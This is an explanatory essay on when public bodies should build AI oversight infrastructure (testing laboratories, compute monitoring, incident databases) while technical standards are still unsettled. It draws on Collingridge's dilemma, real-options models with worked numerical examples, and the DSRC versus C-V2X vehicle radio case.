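# Building oversight infrastructure for AI before technical standards stabilise

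## AI oversight infrastructure and the problem of timing

AI oversight infrastructure is the lasting facilities, equipment, data systems and staff that public bodies use to observe and check artificial intelligence. It includes laboratories that test AI models, systems that track the computing power those models use, and databases of the harm AI causes. Most of it is new, and governments are paying for it while researchers still disagree about how to measure AI systems.

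An agency that builds AI oversight before technical standards stabilise has money now for a system that should last for years, but nobody can tell it what the system will have to measure. On 24 October 2026, for example, the British government promised another £120 million to its AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists two uses for the money, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The institute will therefore hire people and buy equipment while it is still helping to write the rules for using them. Waiting for the rules would leave new models untested in the meantime, but going ahead risks equipping the institute for the wrong tests.

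### Three kinds of infrastructure

An evaluation facility tests what AI models can do and how well their safeguards hold. It needs access to the models (ideally before release), computing power, test questions, secure premises, and people who know enough about hacking or virology to judge a model's answers. Some of its findings are made public. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a public overview of two years of government-led testing, covering cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. Developers can use the results to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and governments can use them to check developers' claims. However, a facility cannot guarantee that it will get what it needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,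 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Compute monitoring tracks the processing used to train or run AI models (compute), which analysts count in operations or chips. It relies on records of who bought specialised chips, where the large data centres are, and how much compute developers report using for training runs. From these records, an agency can work out who is able to train a very large model and which models have crossed a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Regulators need this information to know whom to regulate, export-control officials need it to trace chips, and an evaluation facility could use it to decide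 which models to ask for next.

An incident database collects reports of harm and near misses from companies, users, journalists and other agencies. Staff sort the reports into categories to produce counts, identify patterns and, with luck, give early warnings. Its users include regulators, researchers, insurers and developers who want to avoid a competitor's mistake. The database can also capture faults that testing cannot find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries and multilateral organisations, warns that some faults may appear only in real-world use, so tests before release are inadequate for finding them.

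### What a technical standard is, and when it has settled

A technical standard is an agreed specification for building, measuring or reporting something. Bolt threads are standardised, for example, so a nut from one factory fits a bolt from another. In AI oversight, a standard might specify how a laboratory runs a hacking test, how a developer counts the operations in a training run, or how much harm an error must cause to count as a reportable incident. Agencies that follow the same standard can compare and pool their results.

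Formal standards come from committees. Electropedia's *standard* (2013) reproduces the international definition, which begins "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Seeking consensus gives everyone with a stake a hearing, but it can take a long time.

Other standards, which economists call de facto standards, emerge from market use without a committee. Enough people adopt one design that everyone else finds it worthwhile to follow, sometimes after what Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, call a standards war. Their examples include the 56K modem, which carried internet traffic over telephone lines. Two incompatible versions competed until the rivals adopted a compromise that combined elements of both, and there is evidence that many customers put off buying in the meantime. AI testing standards could develop in the same way. If most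 laboratories adopt the same free testing software, its file formats and scoring rules become the standard, even if a committee later chooses different ones.

Governments can also write a specification into law. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains that World Trade Organization rules distinguish voluntary standards from mandatory "technical regulations". European law has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard, which is voluntary but gives companies that follow it a legal presumption that they comply with EU law. The harmonised standards meant to accompany the EU's AI Act are running late.

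A standard has stabilised when a buyer can reasonably expect equipment that follows it today to remain compatible with other equipment for most of its working life. By then, rival designs have lost their backers, and revisions leave older equipment usable. Publication alone is not enough, because a committee can publish a document that nobody uses, or replace it two years later. Stability is a matter of degree, and it is weak evidence of quality. Farrell and Simcoe describe a long dispute among economists over whether markets sometimes settle too early on an inferior design, with the QWERTY keyboard as the usual example, and find little evidence that could resolve it.

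A further difficulty is that a test of AI models stops being informative once every new model passes it, even if the whole world has agreed on how to run it. A thread gauge, by contrast, remains useful for as long as anyone makes bolts. A standard for testing AI is therefore stable only if people keep agreeing on it and the test keeps distinguishing strong models from weak ones. A committee can secure the agreement, but it can't control how fast the models improve.

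### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general form of the agency's problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify trying to control it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

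*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but the car is hard to change because so many other things depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that technologies grow to rely on one another, so that changing one requires changing many.

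According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people know little about a technology's effects at the start because these become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up, which also entrenches it. They therefore lose the opportunity to act on this knowledge as they gain it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes this problem worse because companies deploy it continuously in high-stakes sectors and may recognise the damage only after much of it has happened.

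In its commonly quoted short form, Collingridge's dilemma describes control as something a government applies to a technology from outside, either too soon or too late. This leaves out that people also have to build the means of control. Early on, nobody is sure what a testing laboratory or reporting system should record. Later, contracts, staff training, software and perhaps statutes depend on its categories, which makes them hard to change. An agency can therefore face the same dilemma with its own instruments, but it has far more control over how easily they can change than over the course of AI.

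Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless, and most of the book is about how to deal with it. Genus and Stirling complain that authors constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of the book. The central remedy is corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. Collingridge also recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing the option with low fixed costs when nobody can predict what a remedy would cost. Drawing on case studies that included nuclear power and the space shuttle, Collingridge identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs of an inflexible project.

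The three kinds of AI oversight differ in how many of these warning signs they show. A secure biological laboratory shows most of them. An incident database shows hardly any, since it is cheap and quick to set up, but it can become entrenched in another way. After five years of reports in one set of categories, changing the categories breaks the comparison with earlier reports. Compute monitoring probably falls in between, depending on whether it relies on paperwork or on special equipment inside data centres. Collingridge also saw a human obstacle to change, which is that experts shield their favoured technology from criticism, and staff who have spent years perfecting a test at an institute have some reason to go on believing in it.

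Croy raises a good objection to this. Corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, so somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know at the start. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money spent on flexibility was wasted. Croy adds that when a problem is pressing, it can be just as reasonable to accept a less flexible design and go ahead.

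The objection seems to weaken Collingridge's general theory more than its use here. Croy rejects the choice between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Forecasts about an electric car in 1990 were much better than forecasts about the car in 1908, because people had decades of experience with cars. Agencies that oversee AI are in a similar middle position. They cannot foresee what models will do in five years, but they can get a fair estimate of what it costs to retrain testers, rewrite software or move records from one format to another, and they can look at what happened to earlier public systems whose builders faced the same choice. They cannot estimate well the harm that a badly designed oversight system would miss. Croy advises pursuing a mixture of designs while knowledge is scarce, and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

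### What a wrong choice costs

Deciding how much flexibility to buy requires two concepts from economics, sunk costs and stranded assets. In 2007, two incompatible disc formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray, were competing to replace the DVD. Suppose a family paid $300 for an HD DVD player that it could resell for $100. The other $200 was a sunk cost, which is spending that the buyer cannot recover after abandoning the investment. In February 2008, Toshiba, the main company behind HD DVD, gave up on the format. The family's player still worked, but new films no longer came out on discs it could play. It had become a stranded asset, which is equipment that loses its use before the end of its working life. Its resale value also fell, so the sunk cost rose towards the full $300.

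To move to the winning format, the family must buy a Blu-ray player and new copies of its films. This is the switching cost, which for public infrastructure is the cost of converting a built system to another standard. It grows with use, because a family with forty HD DVD films has more to replace than a family with two. The neighbours, who kept their old DVD player until the contest was over, avoided these expenses. Their cost of delay was a year or so of blurrier films.

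Waiting was clearly worthwhile for the neighbours, who can still watch last year's films this year. Delaying AI oversight is more harmful, because while nothing is built, nobody prevents or even sees some of the harm that occurs, and data from that time is lost. A regulator that opens an incident database in 2028 will struggle to recover the near misses of 2026, because nobody wrote most of them down.

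Projects with similar budgets can also have different sunk costs. An evaluation facility that changes its methods keeps most of its staff and can put its general-purpose computers to other work. It mainly loses the test questions and the software written around them. A monitoring system that depends on custom hardware could lose nearly everything.

### What exactly is uncertain

"Uncertainty about AI" lumps together several kinds of ignorance, and they respond differently to waiting.

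Uncertainty about capabilities concerns what future models will be able to do and how developers will get them there, and it recurs as models improve. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an agency that postpones a decision for a year to understand today's models will then face quite different ones. Developers might also stop relying on ever larger initial training runs and gain more from later training, or from letting a model work longer on each problem. An oversight system that monitors only the initial runs would then miss much of the progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) therefore urges regulators to develop evaluation and monitoring systems flexible enough for "different modes of progress".

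Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, researchers would still have to find out which tests predict how a model will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic evaluations of the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) remain limited and lack standardisation. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that a result can mislead because the score is inflated or because the test differs materially from real conditions. This uncertainty shrinks mostly when somebody runs tests and compares the results with what happens later, so good measurements would arrive very slowly if every agency waited for them before building anything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took a step towards this kind of testing in July 2026, when it unveiled a platform that, according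 to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

When future law is uncertain, an agency does not know what it will have the power to demand or who will be in charge of it. Both were unclear in the United States in 2026. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that on 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start to use it. The text was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent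 division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office.

Legal uncertainty can end on a particular day, when a legislature votes or a ministry publishes rules, and an agency can do little to bring that day forward. Waiting makes sense if the date is known and close, and if the law will determine what to build. In the autumn of 2026, an American official planning a test facility had no public legal text to work from and no scheduled date for one.

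## Calculating whether to build now, run a pilot or wait

An agency that has not yet built an oversight system holds a real option, the ability but not the obligation to make, change or abandon an investment later, when more is known. The agency gives up at least part of this option's value by building. Since the 1970s, economists have developed ways to value such options, so that a decision-maker can weigh the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks.

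### Where the theory comes from

Under traditional cost-benefit analysis, a project should go ahead if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. They studied irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

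Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the argument in its simplest form. The owner of some land can develop it now, or preserve it now and decide again in the next period. By then, the owner will have learned what development and preservation are worth. An owner who has already developed the land cannot use this knowledge, but one who has waited can pick whichever is better. The value of keeping the choice open is

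`option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])`

where P is the next period's benefit if the land is still wild, D is the benefit if it is developed, and E is the average over everything the owner might learn. Suppose preservation is worth 10 for certain, while development will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. Development is worth 9 on average, so an owner who had to settle the matter today would preserve the land and get 10. An owner who can decide after learning gets 18 half the time and 10 the other half, or 14 on average. The option is worth 4. It can never be worth less than zero, because someone who learns more can always ignore it.

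Financial economists reached the same idea from the stock market, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, likewise treated an investment opportunity as a right to pay a known cost for something whose value keeps changing. One of their examples was a government canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. Building the canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, but the government can easily reverse a decision to wait, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gathered this work in their 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher showed that the basic models from finance and from environmental economics are mathematically equivalent.

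According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, waiting has this value only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants a system for testing AI models, and two draft standards require different designs. Each draft is equally likely to become the standard, and the agency will learn which one does in a year. The figures here are invented, in millions of pounds, and leave out discounting. A system with the right design costs 100 and brings benefits worth 240. If the agency builds the wrong design, it must rebuild from scratch for another 100. Having any full system in the first year, even one with the wrong design, prevents extra harm worth L.

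If the agency waits, it pays 100 for the right design next year, for a net gain of 140, but it prevents none of the first year's harm. If it builds a fixed design now, it pays 100 and has an even chance of paying another 100, so its expected net gain is 90 + L.

It can also build a flexible design for 120 and convert it to the other standard for another 30 if necessary. The expected cost is 120 plus half of 30, or 135, so this option is worth 105 + L. Finally, it can run a pilot that costs 10 and prevents 40% of the first year's harm, then build the right system afterwards, which is worth 130 + 0.4L.

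| Choice | Expected value | L = 10 | L = 30 | L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Run a pilot | 130 + 0.4L | 134 | 142 | 154 |
| Build the flexible design | 105 + L | 115 | 135 | 165 |
| Build a fixed design | 90 + L | 100 | 120 | 150 |

If the cost of delay, L, were zero, the agency would gain 90 from the fixed design and 140 from waiting. The value of waiting is 50 because it avoids an even chance of paying 100 for a rebuild, so the fixed design is better only if L is greater than 50. The traditional test would approve the fixed design even if L were zero, because it compares the gain of 90 with nothing instead of with the gain from waiting.

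With all four choices available, the agency should wait if L is below 25, run a pilot if L is between 25 and about 42, and build the flexible design if L is higher. The pilot's advantage is small even at its greatest, when L is 35 and the pilot is worth 144, compared with 140 for either waiting or the flexible design. A wrong choice loses the most when L is very low or very high. If L is 100, for example, an agency that waits gains 140, but it would have gained 205 by building the flexible design.

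The results also depend on the assumption that the wrong design works as well as the right one for a year. If it prevented only half as much harm, the flexible design would be worth 105 + 0.75L. A pilot that still prevented 40% of the harm would then be the best choice until L reached about 71. An agency that doubts whether its tests measure anything useful therefore has more reason to start with a pilot.

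### When flexibility is worth its price

The flexible and fixed designs both prevent L, so the choice between them depends only on cost. Let e be the extra cost of the flexible design, p the chance that the first choice is wrong, R the cost of rebuilding a fixed design, and c the cost of converting a flexible one. The flexible design adds e + pc to the basic cost, and the fixed design adds pR. Flexibility therefore pays when

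`e < p × (R − c)`

or, in words, when its extra cost is less than the chance of error times the rebuilding cost it saves. In the example, the extra cost is 20 and the expected saving is 0.5 × 70, or 35. Flexibility would stop paying if the chance of error fell below 20/70, which is about 29%.

R is the cost of correcting the mistake, which for an evaluation facility can be far less than the price of a new system. If rebuilding cost 60 instead of 100, flexibility would save only 0.5 × 30, or 15, so the agency should not pay 20 for it. Paying extra for flexibility makes most sense when R is high, as with custom monitoring hardware. The rule also assumes that the agency will carry out the conversion when needed, which public bodies do not always do.

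### How far benefits must exceed costs

In the worked example, the uncertainty ends after a year, but uncertainty about AI capabilities has no end date because each generation of models adds more. McDonald and Siegel's model fits better because in it, a project's value keeps rising and falling unpredictably, without end.

The investor in the model chooses a threshold and builds when the project's value, V, first reaches it. A higher threshold means a larger profit but a longer wait, and V may never get there. If the sunk cost is I and the threshold is T, the opportunity is worth (T − I) × (V/T)^b today. The term (V/T)^b is the average present value of one pound paid on the day V reaches T, and the exponent b measures how heavily waiting reduces it. The best threshold, which economists write as V\*, is

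`V*/I = b/(b − 1)`

`b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √(((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²)`

Here r is the yearly discount rate, and d is the return forgone by waiting a year, as a fraction of V. V grows on average at a yearly rate of r − d, and s is its volatility. If s is 0.2, V typically moves up or down by about 20% in a year.

With r and d both at 0.04 and s at 0.2, b is 2 and the threshold ratio is also 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The published version of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) is best known for this result, and McDonald and Siegel regarded the values behind such a result as reasonable. Doubling the volatility to 0.4 raises the ratio to about 3.7. They also calculated that when a project's benefits only just equal its cost, so that building it today would gain nothing, the right to build it later can still be worth 25 cents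 per dollar of cost.

For AI oversight, d probably matters most, because it includes the harm that a working system would prevent each year. If the whole system is worth £240 million and would prevent £29 million of harm in a year, d is about 0.12. With s back at 0.2, the ratio drops to about 1.2, so the benefits need to exceed the cost by only about a fifth. Even with s at 0.4, the ratio is 1.8 instead of 3.7. High uncertainty is therefore a weak reason to wait if the system would do a lot of good in the meantime.

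McDonald and Siegel also considered an opportunity that might suddenly become worthless, which lowers the threshold for investing just as a higher interest rate does. An agency that may lose its funding after the next election is in a similar position, so it should accept a smaller margin before building.

The formula needs to be used carefully outside finance. A testing laboratory has no quoted price, as a share does, and its value might jump suddenly when a new model comes out. The formula also covers only how valuable a system will be, not which of two designs is right. It is most useful for showing which way the margin moves, and roughly how far, when the harm from delay increases.

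### When waiting teaches nothing

In the calculations so far, the value of waiting depends on the assumption that knowledge arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning" and pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed it in their model, where the owner learns about the consequences of development whether or not anyone develops anything.

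In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) examined what happens without this assumption. Suppose a project will pay 2.8 when complete. The first phase costs 1 and has an even chance of finishing the job. If it doesn't, a second phase costing 4 is needed. The firm can learn whether one phase is enough only by building it, not by waiting. The expected cost is 3, so the traditional test rejects the project. But the firm should pay for the first phase and abandon the project if the second is needed, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 2.8 − 1, or 0.4.

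Pindyck contrasted this with a project that pays 3.2 and costs 3 today, but will cost either 2 or 4 next year, with equal chances, because the price of materials is changing. Building now gains 0.2, but a firm that waits and builds only if the price falls can expect 0.6. Waiting is better here because the firm will learn the price whether or not it builds. Large projects often involve both kinds of uncertainty. Pindyck's main example was nuclear power plants in the 1980s, where builders discovered the engineering difficulties only during construction and regulators might change the requirements at any time.

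An AI oversight agency faces the same mixture, because waiting can settle what the law requires but not which tests work. Let q be the chance that a year of waiting shows which design is right, and suppose that otherwise the agency builds the flexible design a year late. In the worked example, waiting is then worth 105 + 35q, and building the flexible design now is better whenever L is more than 35q. If the uncertainty is about a legal text due within the year, q might be 0.9, and the agency should wait unless L is above about 32. If the uncertainty is about measurement and nobody else is running the tests, q might be 0.1, and an L of 4 would justify building now.

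In the worked example, the pilot was a cheap way to prevent some harm until the answer arrived from elsewhere, but now it may be the only way to get an answer. An agency could instead let another government run the first pilot and copy the results, but if every government does this, no one will run a pilot.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explained that irreversible spending gives governments a reason to delay climate policy, while irreversible harm gives them a reason to act now. If a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their emissions, the money can't be recovered even if the pollution turns out to be less serious than people feared. However, greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, so acting now also prevents damage that nobody could reverse later, which Pindyck calls a "sunk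 benefit". Traditional cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it is biased towards policies with large sunk costs and against those that prevent permanent damage.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied two opposing ways a society might respond if it expects to learn more. It might emit less today to avoid permanent environmental damage, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning means society should pollute less now if policies have no sunk costs. If some of the costs are sunk, uncertainty could favour either more or less pollution now, so a government cannot decide whether to hurry from the theory alone.

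If, in the worked example, every £1 of first-year harm causes another £1 of later damage that no future system can undo, the true cost of delay doubles to 2L. The agency should then start a pilot when first-year harm reaches 12.5, and build the flexible design at about 21. Choosing the wrong fixed design wastes at most 100 in sunk costs, but there is no obvious limit to the harm an advanced AI system might do.

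L is the harm that the system would prevent, not all the harm that AI causes, so the argument above does not justify building every kind of oversight at once. If a laboratory discovers a dangerous ability and nobody has the power or the will to act on the finding, L is close to zero, however severe the danger. The case for building early therefore depends heavily on what developers and governments would do with the results.

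### A model of firms adopting AI

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) applies real options to company valuation. No published model seems to apply real options to a public body that oversees AI, so Tewari's is one of the closest available.

The model has two dates, and the best available AI improves by an uncertain amount between them. The firm's surplus depends on the quality of the AI it uses and on its own capability, which includes its data, its staff's skills and its ability to check results. Deploying at the first date has a sunk cost. The firm earns money at once and learns from the deployment, but the installed system captures only a fraction of the later improvement in AI. Tewari uses this fraction as a measure of modularity, or how easily the firm can swap in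 a new model. A pilot costs less and earns nothing, but it raises the firm's capability. Waiting is free, but the firm learns nothing from it. At the second date, a firm that has waited or run a pilot sees the new AI and deploys it only if that is profitable. Tewari assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, can always find the money and has no competitors.

If uncertainty about future AI rises but the average outcome stays the same, waiting and piloting become more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if the technology turns out worse than hoped. The value of deploying now does not change, because it depends only on the average. Faster expected progress can make deploying now less attractive if the installed system would benefit little from it, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. A pilot is better than waiting only if the capability it builds is worth more than the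 pilot costs, and it is the best of the three options if it builds enough capability. The firm also learns by running a full system, which favours deploying now.

Tewari illustrates the results with a deployment cost of 2 and a current AI quality of 1. If the firm expects quality to rise to 1.8 and its system would capture 20% of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. With a more modular system that captures 80%, deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari's formula also gives the smallest share of the improvement that a system must capture to justify deploying now. This is about 66% if the firm expects quality to reach 1.4, about 48% at 1.8 and about 73% at 2.4. Some progress strengthens the case for deploying a modular system because there is more improvement to capture, but beyond a certain point further progress strengthens the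 case for a pilot more.

The results about pilots and modularity should carry over to public oversight, where an agency has to judge how much of its system will still be useful after the models or the standards change. Tewari advises firms to use pilots to learn things that outlast the current model, such as how to measure quality and which cases need human judgement. An AI testing laboratory might similarly learn how to get secure access to a developer's models, recruit specialists, and compare a model's score with what happens in use. The laboratory would learn much less from a pilot that only produced scores on this year's test questions. Tewari also recommends deciding in advance what would lead to full deployment and what would end the pilot, because a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense.

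The waiting paradox is harder to apply to oversight. A firm that postpones deployment mainly gives up its own profits, but an agency that postpones oversight leaves other people exposed to harm. Faster progress makes today's equipment go out of date sooner, which favours waiting, but it may also increase the harm done during the delay. The agency cannot assume that the first effect is larger. A pilot of an oversight system can also prevent some harm while it runs, unlike Tewari's pilots, which earn nothing.

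Modularity is free in the model, although Tewari accepts that it can add cost and complexity in practice. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real firms. According to the paper's disclosure, Tewari also works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and may hold investments whose value the subject could affect.

### Regulating AI while learning about its harms

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a government that controls how fast society adopts AI while learning how harmful it is. In the model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

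In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster happens after 20 years on average, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%. They also assume damage of one to five times a sector's output and growth of 2% a year under the old technology. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60, because more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of that damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the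 most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

Their model assumes that society learns about AI's harms at the same speed however little AI it uses. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through real use. If a government can withdraw AI when it proves harmful, learning by doing is a reason to adopt it sooner.

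Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2 (0.4 × 3 − 1). But full adoption reveals whether the damage is real, so there is a 60% chance of safely gaining another 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is a gain of 0.4. A government that could learn the same thing in a laboratory would not need to accept the initial loss.

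Gans finds that if adoption can't be reversed, the answer depends on what the government already believes. A government that would have adopted AI fully may hold back, while one that would have rejected it may allow a little to learn more. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about where knowledge of harm comes from and whether adoption can be reversed.

Both models suggest why laboratories and incident databases are valuable, though neither model includes them. An evaluation facility makes lab learning faster, and Gans thinks that making lab learning more precise could be a fruitful policy, since it may be the cheapest way to learn. However, lab learning works only if AI behaves in the world much as it did in the laboratory. Gans doubts that it will when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change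 behaviour once everyone uses it. Incident databases help with such harms because they let governments learn more from AI already in use. Companies are deploying AI widely without waiting for laboratory results, so some learning by doing will take place whatever governments prefer, but much of it will be lost without a database.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The main objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the numbers that go into them. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the parameters that determine the best path. An official who writes down a 50% chance of choosing the wrong design may be guessing, and using that figure in a calculation can make it seem better founded than it is.

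The objection is weaker for the cost of conversion, which an agency can estimate by asking suppliers or looking at earlier projects, such as Utah's conversion of its roadside radios to a different standard. The chance of error and the harm prevented are much harder to estimate.

One reply is to calculate a break-even value and ask only whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower. With L at 60, the worked example favours the flexible design if the chance of error is above about 29%, and the fixed design if it is below. The agency would pick whichever of the two draft standards was more likely to win, so the chance of error cannot exceed 50%. Estimates of 35% and 45% both favour the flexible design, so officials need to know only whether one draft is already a strong favourite. Committee members may be able to tell them.

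The same method helps with L if the harm is familiar. It is easier to judge whether a year of oversight would prevent more than £42 million of fraud than to forecast the exact amount. The method helps much less with rare catastrophes. For a disaster that would cost £10 billion, the flexible design is the best choice if its chance of preventing the disaster in the first year is more than about 0.4%. Few people could say whether the true chance is 0.4% or 0.04%, and the recommendation depends on which is right.

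Robust decision methods are designed to work without a single set of probabilities. Under one of them, minimax regret, the agency compares each choice with what it would have done with perfect foresight, and picks the one whose worst shortfall is smallest. With foresight, the agency would have built the right fixed design immediately and gained 140 + L. Building the wrong fixed design falls short of that by 100. The flexible design falls short by at most 50, which is its extra 20 plus 30 for conversion. Waiting falls short by L, and the pilot by 10 + 0.6L. If officials believe L could be anything up to 60, the pilot is the safest choice, with a worst shortfall of 46. If L could be more than about 67, the flexible design is safer.

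This removes the chance of error from the calculation, but officials still have to decide how large L could be. Anyone who can imagine a bad enough disaster, and a system that would prevent it, can always make the calculation favour building. The method also gives a far-fetched case as much weight as a likely one.

A broader approach is to calculate each plan's results under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them, and find out where it does badly. A pilot, for example, does badly if harm is already high or if its lessons do not apply to a full system. An agency can set trigger points for both, which are observable conditions chosen in advance to start a planned change or review. It might commit to building the full system once serious incidents pass a certain number, and to reviewing the pilot if its test results fail to predict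 what happens in use. The agency must still choose the thresholds, but it can do so before it has a pilot to defend.

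## Two rival car radio standards: DSRC and cellular V2X

American road agencies have already had to build a public system before it was clear which of two incompatible standards would win. During the 2010s, several states installed radios that let traffic signals communicate with vehicles. They used dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a system derived from Wi-Fi, because federal rules allowed nothing else in normal use. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, chose cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), a rival derived from mobile-phone standards. The FCC will remove the last DSRC roadside radios from its licences on 14 December 2026 and has refused to compensate their owners. Utah, one of those owners, has itemised what the change would cost.

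### What the radios do

A car with one of these radios broadcasts its speed, direction, turning angle, recent path and braking. According to the FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2020), the order that chose C-V2X, nearby cars with compatible radios can use this "basic safety message" to warn their drivers about a collision ahead or an unsafe left turn. Cameras and radar can give many of the same warnings, but they generally need a clear view. A radio can pick up a car hidden behind a lorry if that car also has one.

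Agencies also mount radios on traffic signals and roadside poles. These roadside units send passing vehicles the timing of the lights, the lane layout of a junction, or a warning of ice around the next bend.

A radio provides almost no benefit if no other car in the city has one, because a warning between two cars works only if both have compatible radios. If one car in ten has a radio, and these cars are evenly spread, the system covers only one in a hundred encounters. Roadside units are also of little use until vehicles can receive their messages. Each driver and each city therefore has a reason to let others buy first.

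An agency can avoid this problem if it owns both ends of the connection. Utah put radios in its buses, snow ploughs and traffic signals, so that a late bus can get a green light sooner and a plough can clear a road without stopping. The system was useful as soon as it was switched on, even though no private car could communicate with it.

### Twenty years of DSRC

In 1998 Congress told the FCC to consider what frequencies connected vehicles would need. In October 1999 the FCC reserved a 75-megahertz (MHz) band for DSRC. It expected people to use the band for toll collection, traffic alerts, control of traffic lights and electronic inspection of moving trucks.

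The FCC usually lets licence holders choose their own technology, but in 2003 it required everyone in this band to follow a single DSRC standard. It thought this would help vehicles and roadside equipment from different makers work together, speed up adoption and cut costs. The first version of the message standard came out in 2006, the engineering association IEEE published a newer radio standard in 2010, and the message standard changed again in 2016, but the FCC's rules still cited the 2003 document in 2020.

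Few people bought the radios. State highway officials counted 6,182 roadside units and 15,506 equipped vehicles in 2020, mostly in government-funded trials. The FCC noted that the US Department of Transportation had spent more than $1 billion on testing and deployment. The equipped vehicles were concentrated in a few test areas, and many were buses and police cars. If they had been spread evenly among the country's roughly 274 million registered vehicles, the chance that two vehicles meeting on the road both had radios would have been about one in 300 million.

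In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's vehicle safety regulator, published a proposal to require DSRC radios in new cars. The rule would have spared buyers and carmakers from having to adopt the radios before others did. But NHTSA never adopted the rule and formally withdrew the proposal in 2023.

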